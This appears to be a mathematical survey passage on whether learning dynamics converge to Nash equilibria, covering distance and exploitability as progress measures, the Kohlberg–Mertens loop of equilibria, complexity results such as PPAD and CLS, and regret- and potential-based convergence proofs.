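The equilibria are $(0, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. At the last, each driver's coin toss makes the other indifferent between left and right. The point $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ lies halfway between the first and third equilibria but is not an equilibrium, because either driver could raise its payoff from $0.625$ to $0.75$ by always keeping left.

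Under gradient play, each driver follows the gradient of its own payoff, so $\dot a = 2b - 1$ and $\dot b = 2a - 1$. The difference $a - b$ decays, while the deviation of $a + b$ from $1$ grows exponentially until $(a, b)$ reaches a corner. From $(0.55, 0.55)$, the strategies move along the diagonal to $(1, 1)$.

| $a = b$ | Payoff of each driver | Distance to $\mathcal{Z}^*$ | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
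| 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.071 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.354 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.071 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The drivers converge, but their distance to the equilibrium set first rises fivefold. It rises at least that much along every continuous path from that start to the corner, because the path must cross the line $a + b = \tfrac32$, where the distance is at least $\sqrt2/4 \approx 0.354$. Points on this line are equally far from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(1, 1)$, so the squared distance has a kink there. Cherukuri and colleagues handle such kinks with a generalised gradient, which contains $2(z - p)$ for every nearest point $p$ and all averages of these vectors. At $(0.75, 0.75)$ it is a segment through zero, because the drivers can reduce the distance by moving either way along the diagonal.

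Changing the learning rule does not help, because no continuous dynamics in this game can make the distance tend to zero from every start without ever rising. Suppose some dynamics did. Drivers who start within $0.35$ of an equilibrium could not leave its neighbourhood, so they would converge to it. Every other start would eventually lead into one of the three neighbourhoods, and by continuity nearby starts would lead into the same one. Every start in the square would then lead to the same equilibrium, which is impossible because each of the three equilibria attracts its own neighbourhood.

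The argument uses only the facts that distance is continuous, zero at all three equilibria and positive elsewhere. Exploitability has the same properties, so the argument rules it out too. A progress measure for this game has to rank some equilibria above others. The common payoff $u$ does this, since it is $\tfrac12$ at the middle equilibrium and $1$ at the corner equilibria, and under gradient play it rises at the rate $(2a-1)^2 + (2b-1)^2$.

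### Being near an equilibrium and having little to gain

In the matrix game $A_\delta$, a pair of strategies at a distance of $0.70$ from the equilibrium had a gap of only $0.01$. This mismatch is manageable because a linear programme finds an exact equilibrium of any matrix game in polynomial time. With three or more players and general payoffs, finding a point near an equilibrium appears to be much harder than finding one where no player can gain much by changing strategy alone.

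Etessami and Yannakakis (2007), in *On the complexity of Nash Equilibria and other Fixed Points*, distinguished strong from weak approximation of equilibria. A strong $\varepsilon$-approximation is a strategy profile whose probabilities are all within $\varepsilon$ of those in some exact equilibrium. An ordinary $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, which corresponds to weak approximation, only ensures that no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. The names come from the continuous map that John Nash used to prove that equilibria exist. It maps strategy profiles to strategy profiles, and its fixed points are the equilibria. A weak approximation is a point that the map barely moves, and a strong one is a point near a fixed point.

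Batziou, Hansen and Høgh (2021) report in *Strong Approximate Consensus Halving and the Borsuk-Ulam Theorem* that an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium may be far from every equilibrium unless $\varepsilon$ is doubly exponentially small in the size of the game. Numbers this small can arise with three players because payoffs multiply the opponents' probabilities together, so a chain of equilibrium conditions can square a probability repeatedly. Ten squarings turn $\tfrac12$ into about $10^{-308}$, and a payoff advantage that small can determine where the equilibrium lies.

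In fair division, a nearly fair cut can be far from every exactly fair one, and a cut close to an exactly fair one can be very unfair. Suppose a person values only the two ends of a strip of length 1, the first $0.005$ at $0.505$ in total and the last $0.005$ at $0.495$, with the value spread evenly within each end. The only cut that halves the value exactly is at about $0.00495$. A cut at $0.99$ is fair to within $0.01$ but is almost the full length of the strip away from the exact cut. A cut at $0$ is within $0.005$ of the exact cut but leaves one side with everything. In a finite game, strategies close enough to an equilibrium are always an approximate equilibrium, because payoffs change at a bounded rate as the strategies change.

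Computer scientists compare such search problems by reducing one to another. In *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, Yannakakis (2008) reviews two classes of them. PPAD contains the problems that reduce to finding an equilibrium of a two-player game with general payoffs. FIXP contains those that ask for a fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations. Finding an equilibrium with three or more players is FIXP-complete, meaning that every problem in the class reduces to it. Finding an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is only PPAD-complete. For three players, Etessami and Yannakakis prove that approximating even one probability of an exact equilibrium to within any constant below $\tfrac12$ is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is below a given bound. That decision may require a great many digits when the sum is close to the bound.

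A learning rule that quickly reduces exploitability in a three-player game may give very little information about where the equilibria are. The contrast between approximate and exact equilibria is weaker in two-player games, because computing an exact equilibrium and computing a good $\varepsilon$-equilibrium are both PPAD-complete.

### A loop of equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) showed in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that no dynamics converge to the equilibria of every game. Their counterexample is a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced in 1986.

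| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six cells are equilibria: (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2) and (3,1), with the row named first. From each cell to the next, and from the last back to the first, one player switches between two actions that give it the same payoff, while the other player's action is a best response to any mixture of the two. All these mixtures are therefore equilibria too. The equilibrium set is a closed loop of six segments in the four-dimensional space of strategy pairs. It is not convex, because halfway between (1,1) and (2,2) each player could gain $0.5$ by deviating.

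The theorem of Milionis and colleagues covers any deterministic dynamics in which the current strategies alone determine what follows. It depends on their definition of convergence, which requires the chain recurrent points to be exactly the equilibria. A point is chain recurrent if the dynamics can return to it with the help of finitely many jumps, however small the jumps are required to be. By a theorem of Charles Conley, convergence in this sense gives a continuous Lyapunov function that strictly decreases along trajectories outside the equilibrium set and is constant on each connected component of that set.

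Suppose some dynamics met this demand. Every trajectory would approach the loop, so after some long time $T$ the dynamics would have carried the whole strategy space into a thin tube around the loop. The strategy space is a product of two triangles and has no holes, so a rubber band laid along the loop can be shrunk to a point inside the space. If the dynamics act for time $T$ on every stage of this shrinking, the resulting bands all lie in the tube and still shrink to a point. But the dynamics carry the loop continuously into itself, so the first of these bands still goes once around the tube, and such a band cannot shrink to a point without leaving the tube.

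Milionis and colleagues use the Conley index, an algebraic invariant that records holes, to show that the dynamics cannot converge to the loop of equilibria from every starting point, because the loop has the index of a circle and the strategy space has that of a ball. If the loop attracts all nearby points and the dynamics can run backwards in time, there must also be a rest point that is not an equilibrium.

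The rubber band argument also rules out dynamics under which the distance to $\mathcal{Z}^*$ never rises and always tends to zero, because such dynamics would again carry the loop into itself and everything else into the tube. The obstacle in this game is the hole in the middle of the equilibrium set, whereas in the drivers' game it was that the set is disconnected. A convex set is connected and has no holes.

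A two-player game is degenerate if some strategy that mixes $k$ actions has more than $k$ best responses. The Kohlberg–Mertens game is degenerate because Row 2 alone has three. Non-degenerate games, which include almost all games, have an odd, finite number of equilibria. For these games, Milionis and colleagues construct dynamics that do converge in their sense. The players move straight toward one fixed equilibrium at a speed proportional to their exploitability, so they also stop at any other equilibrium they reach.

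The theorem's obstruction also applies to $\varepsilon$-equilibria when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game these form a thick ring around the loop. Calculations by Milionis and colleagues show that, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the hole in the ring stays open up to at least $\varepsilon = 0.09$ and closes before $0.12$. The obstruction carries over to all games with sufficiently similar payoffs, which form a set of positive measure. However, this version relies on a strong requirement, that every $\varepsilon$-equilibrium be chain recurrent. Almost all of these similar games are non-degenerate, so players can still converge to one exact equilibrium.

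The theorem also does not cover methods that use memory or randomness. OGDA, for example, uses the previous gradient, and Hart and Mas-Colell found a random rule that converges almost surely to approximate equilibria.

### Heading for one equilibrium

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, sort out the possible meanings of convergence, from weakest to strongest.

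| Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A | From every start, the strategies converge to an equilibrium |
| B | A holds, and some Lyapunov function falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium |
| C | B holds, every equilibrium is a rest point, and the Lyapunov function is constant on each connected piece of the equilibrium set |

Definition A allows several equilibria to lie on a ring, with trajectories leading from each to the next. Players then reach an equilibrium from every starting point, but a small deviation from it can send them to the next one. Definition B rules this out. Requiring equilibria to be rest points loses no generality, because one can always slow the players down as their exploitability vanishes. The impossibility theorem is about definition C and covers only degenerate games.

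B is achievable in every game. If the players move in a straight line towards a fixed equilibrium $z$, the distance to $z$ is a Lyapunov function. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game this does not contradict the theorem, because the distance to $z$ varies around the loop of equilibria. The proof works only because it singles out one equilibrium, which was unnecessary where the equilibrium set was convex and the distance to the whole set could be used.

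However, the players would have to know $z$. Biggar and colleagues show that computing even one step of such dynamics is as hard as finding an equilibrium. The direction of the step defines a line that contains $z$. On this line the strategies depend on a single unknown, so the equilibrium conditions become quadratic inequalities, and sorting their roots finds every equilibrium on the line. For example, if the drivers at $(0.9, 0.6)$ received the direction $(-0.4, -0.1)$, they could search the points $(0.9 - 0.4\lambda,\ 0.6 - 0.1\lambda)$ and find $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ at $\lambda = 1$. If each step were computable in polynomial time for all games, P would therefore equal PPAD, which few researchers believe.

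A second construction lets every equilibrium attract some players. It orders the equilibria along a line and cuts the strategy space through every second one. Players on a cut move toward the equilibrium in it, and players between cuts move toward the equilibrium there, with a smooth transition near the cuts. The drivers' game has one cut, $a + b = 1$. Drivers on it move toward the middle, and the rest move toward the nearer corner, much as in gradient play. This construction is also hard to compute. From a random point, the direction of motion almost never points exactly at an equilibrium if there are several, and always does if there is only one. Computing one step from a random point would therefore be enough to tell whether the equilibrium is unique. Deciding uniqueness is NP-hard, so an efficient version of the construction would imply NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that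 efficient randomised algorithms solve with one-sided error.

### Lyapunov functions that are easy to compute

Other dynamics might avoid these traps, so Biggar and colleagues also prove a result that does not depend on the construction. If some dynamics converged in every game, and both a step of the dynamics and a Lyapunov function for them could be computed in polynomial time, then the complexity classes PPAD and CLS would be equal.

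Dynamics paired with a score that improves at every step until the players reach an equilibrium would turn the search for an equilibrium into a local search. If strategies have a fixed number of digits, there are finitely many of them, and each has a score and a successor under the dynamics. The class PLS contains exactly the problems of this kind, where each improvement is easy to find but the number of improvements may be exponential. All of PPAD would then lie in PLS. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved in 2021 that CLS consists of the problems in both classes, so PPAD and CLS would coincide. Researchers generally believe that they differ.

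This holds even if the dynamics take exponentially many steps. The proof does assume that they reach an exact equilibrium after finitely many steps, on strategies with a bounded number of digits, which is a stronger condition than convergence in the limit. Under that assumption, general games probably have no analogue of the computable measures used for min-max problems, such as the squared length $V_t$ for extragradient. The distance to a chosen equilibrium falls, but it can't be computed in advance. Exploitability is computable, but it cannot always fall.

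The question is open for dynamics without a Lyapunov function. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if any convergent dynamics can be computed step by step in polynomial time for all games, then P = PPAD. They also explain why the usual kind of proof, in which the prover queries the dynamics at a few points and derives an equilibrium from the answers, is unlikely to work. An adversary can answer every query with a tiny step of a standard learning rule, which the prover could have computed without the query. After the last query, the adversary can still construct convergent dynamics that match every answer and head straight for one equilibrium everywhere except in tiny balls around the queried points.

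### Where distance still works

All these results concern rules that must succeed in every game. Particular games can be much kinder, even when their equilibrium sets are not convex. Cherukuri and colleagues study the min-max problem

$$f(x, y) = (\|x\| - 1)^4 - y^2\|x\|^2, \qquad x \in \mathbb{R}^2,\ y \in \mathbb{R}.$$

Its saddle points are all the points with $\|x\| = 1$ and $y = 0$, a circle. The function is not convex in $x$ near any of them. Write $r = \|x\|$. Gradient play leaves the direction of $x$ unchanged and gives

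$$\dot r = -4(r - 1)^3 + 2ry^2, \qquad \dot y = -2r^2y.$$

The distance to the circle is $\sqrt{(r-1)^2 + y^2}$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\,\mathrm{dist}^2 = (r-1)\,\dot r + y\,\dot y = -4(r-1)^4 - 2ry^2.$$

This is negative everywhere off the circle except at $x = 0$, where all points of the circle are equally near and $f$ is not differentiable. Players who start at $x = (0.3, 0.4)$ and any $y$ end at $x = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $y = 0$, the saddle point nearest to their start.

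The general theorem of Cherukuri and colleagues guarantees convergence from points near the saddle set. Its conditions apply only along lines that leave the set at right angles. On these lines $f$ must be convex in $x$ and concave in $y$ with some minimum growth, and the interaction between the players must be weak by comparison. For this function, the calculation above shows convergence from every start with $x \ne 0$.

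The players do not approach every saddle point, however. From $x = (0.5, 0)$ and $y = 0$ they move to $(1, 0)$ and away from $(-1, 0)$. Gradient play is therefore not Fejér monotone with respect to the circle, and proving convergence to a single point requires a separate argument, such as that the direction of $x$ stays fixed.

Conversely, a convex solution set does not guarantee that distance works as a progress measure. The saddle points of $f(x, y) = xy^2$, for real $x$ and $y$, form the half-line $x \le 0$, $y = 0$. Gradient play has $\dot x = -y^2$ and $\dot y = 2xy$, which keeps $x^2 + y^2/2$ constant. From $(5, 5)$ the players travel along an ellipse to about $(-6.12, 0)$. Their distance to the half-line rises from $7.07$ to $8.66$ as they cross $x = 0$, then falls to zero.

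But the distance to some of the saddle points falls all the way. For $z^* = (-k, 0)$,

$$\langle F(z), z - z^* \rangle = y^2(k - x),$$

which is non-negative as long as $x \le k$. The distance to $(-10, 0)$ goes steadily from $15.8$ to $3.9$.

Alcantara (2026), in *Degenerate Preconditioned Proximal Point Algorithms as Forward Methods for Nonmonotone Inclusions*, builds a theory on conditions of this type. Suppose that for some $\beta > 0$ and every $z$

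$$\langle F(z), z - z^* \rangle \ge \beta\,\|F(z)\|^2,$$

but only for solutions $z^*$ in a chosen subset $S$. Expanding the square for the step $z_{t+1} = z_t - \lambda F(z_t)$ gives

$$\|z_{t+1} - z^*\|^2 \le \|z_t - z^*\|^2 - \lambda(2\beta - \lambda)\,\|F(z_t)\|^2.$$

For $\lambda \le 2\beta$, the players' distance to each point of $S$ never increases. Alcantara applies this to proximal point methods, whose steps take this form for a suitable operator $F$. Under metric subregularity, local linear rates hold even if the right-hand side of the condition also contains a small negative multiple of $\|z - z^*\|^2$. When $S$ is small, the last step of Popov's proof can fail, because it uses the limit point as the comparison point and the inequality is not assumed to hold there if the limit point lies outside $S$.

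### Regret and potentials in place of distance

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022), in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, avoid comparison points altogether. For OGDA and related methods, a player's regret is at most a constant, plus a multiple of the squared changes in its payoffs, minus a multiple of the squared changes in its own strategy. Payoffs change only when the opponents move. With a small step size, the negative terms of all players together outweigh the positive ones. If the regrets of all players add up to at least zero, then

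$$0 \le \sum_i \mathrm{Reg}_i \le \sum_i \alpha_i - \frac12\sum_i\sum_t \gamma_i\,\|x_{i,t} - x_{i,t-1}\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}_i$ is the regret of player $i$, $x_{i,t}$ is its strategy in round $t$, and $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are positive constants. The total squared movement is therefore bounded, and as in the earlier proof for OGDA in matrix games, one of the first $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ iterates must be an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

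The players' regrets sum to at least zero in matrix games, in the zero-sum networks of the earlier section, and in games with the same incentives as a zero-sum game. For example, if Odd receives a bonus in matching pennies whenever Even shows heads, the payoffs no longer cancel, but no incentive changes because the bonus does not depend on what Odd does. Unlike the distance proofs, the regret proof works even if the players use different algorithms, but it needs a smooth regulariser, so it covers OGDA but not OMWU.

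In other games the sum of regrets can be very negative. If the players never come near an equilibrium, they keep changing their strategies, and the inequality implies that their total regret is below a negative multiple of $T$. Together they then earn more than their best fixed strategies would have earned. In many games, such as certain auctions and routing games, low regret guarantees a certain share of the best possible total payoff. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the players either come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, as measured by exploitability, or exceed that share on average.

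In potential games, a single function, the potential, records every player's gain from a deviation, so it is a natural measure of progress. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size $\eta$, each round of mirror descent raises the potential by at least $1/(2\eta)$ times the squared movement in that round. In the drivers' game the potential is the common payoff in the table, which rises from $0.505$ to $1$ while distance and exploitability go up and down.

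Being almost zero-sum is not enough for convergence. In an unconstrained game, let one player maximise $x_1y_1 + \delta x_2y_2$ and the other $-x_1y_1 + \delta x_2y_2$. The payoffs sum to $2\delta x_2y_2$, which is small when $\delta$ is small, but $x_2$ and $y_2$ reinforce each other. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, players who start with $x_2 = y_2 \ne 0$ double these coordinates about every 700 steps of OGDA, indefinitely. OGDA converges in the exactly zero-sum version, where the other player maximises $-x_1y_1 - \delta x_2y_2$. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that a game in which OGDA diverges exists at any distance from zero-sum, however small. Harmonic games keep a convex set of centres and avoid this instability, but they have to satisfy their defining condition exactly.

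For OMWU, the guarantees outside zero-sum games are local. In *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes*, Hadiji and Sachs (2026) let the players of a two-player game use different step sizes $\eta_x$ and $\eta_y$. They find that an equilibrium attracts nearby play when the product $\eta_x\eta_y$ is below a threshold and is unstable when the product is above it. Gradient steps on $f = xy$ show why the product matters. If $x$ is measured in units of $\sqrt{\eta_x}$ and $y$ in units of $\sqrt{\eta_y}$, both players have the same step size, $\sqrt{\eta_x\eta_y}$, and the matching progress measure is the weighted squared distance $x^2/\eta_x + y^2/\eta_y$.

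OMWU can move away from some equilibria even when it starts close to them, however small the step size. For example, two drivers who start near $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and both favour the same side of the road move away from that equilibrium.

Hadiji and Sachs prove convergence from every fully mixed start only for zero-sum games with finitely many rest points, when $\eta_x\eta_y$ times the square of the largest absolute payoff is at most $\tfrac16$. In matching pennies, one player can therefore use a step size of $1.6$ if the other uses $0.1$. Their simulations show similar behaviour in a game that is not zero-sum, but they give no theorem to explain it.
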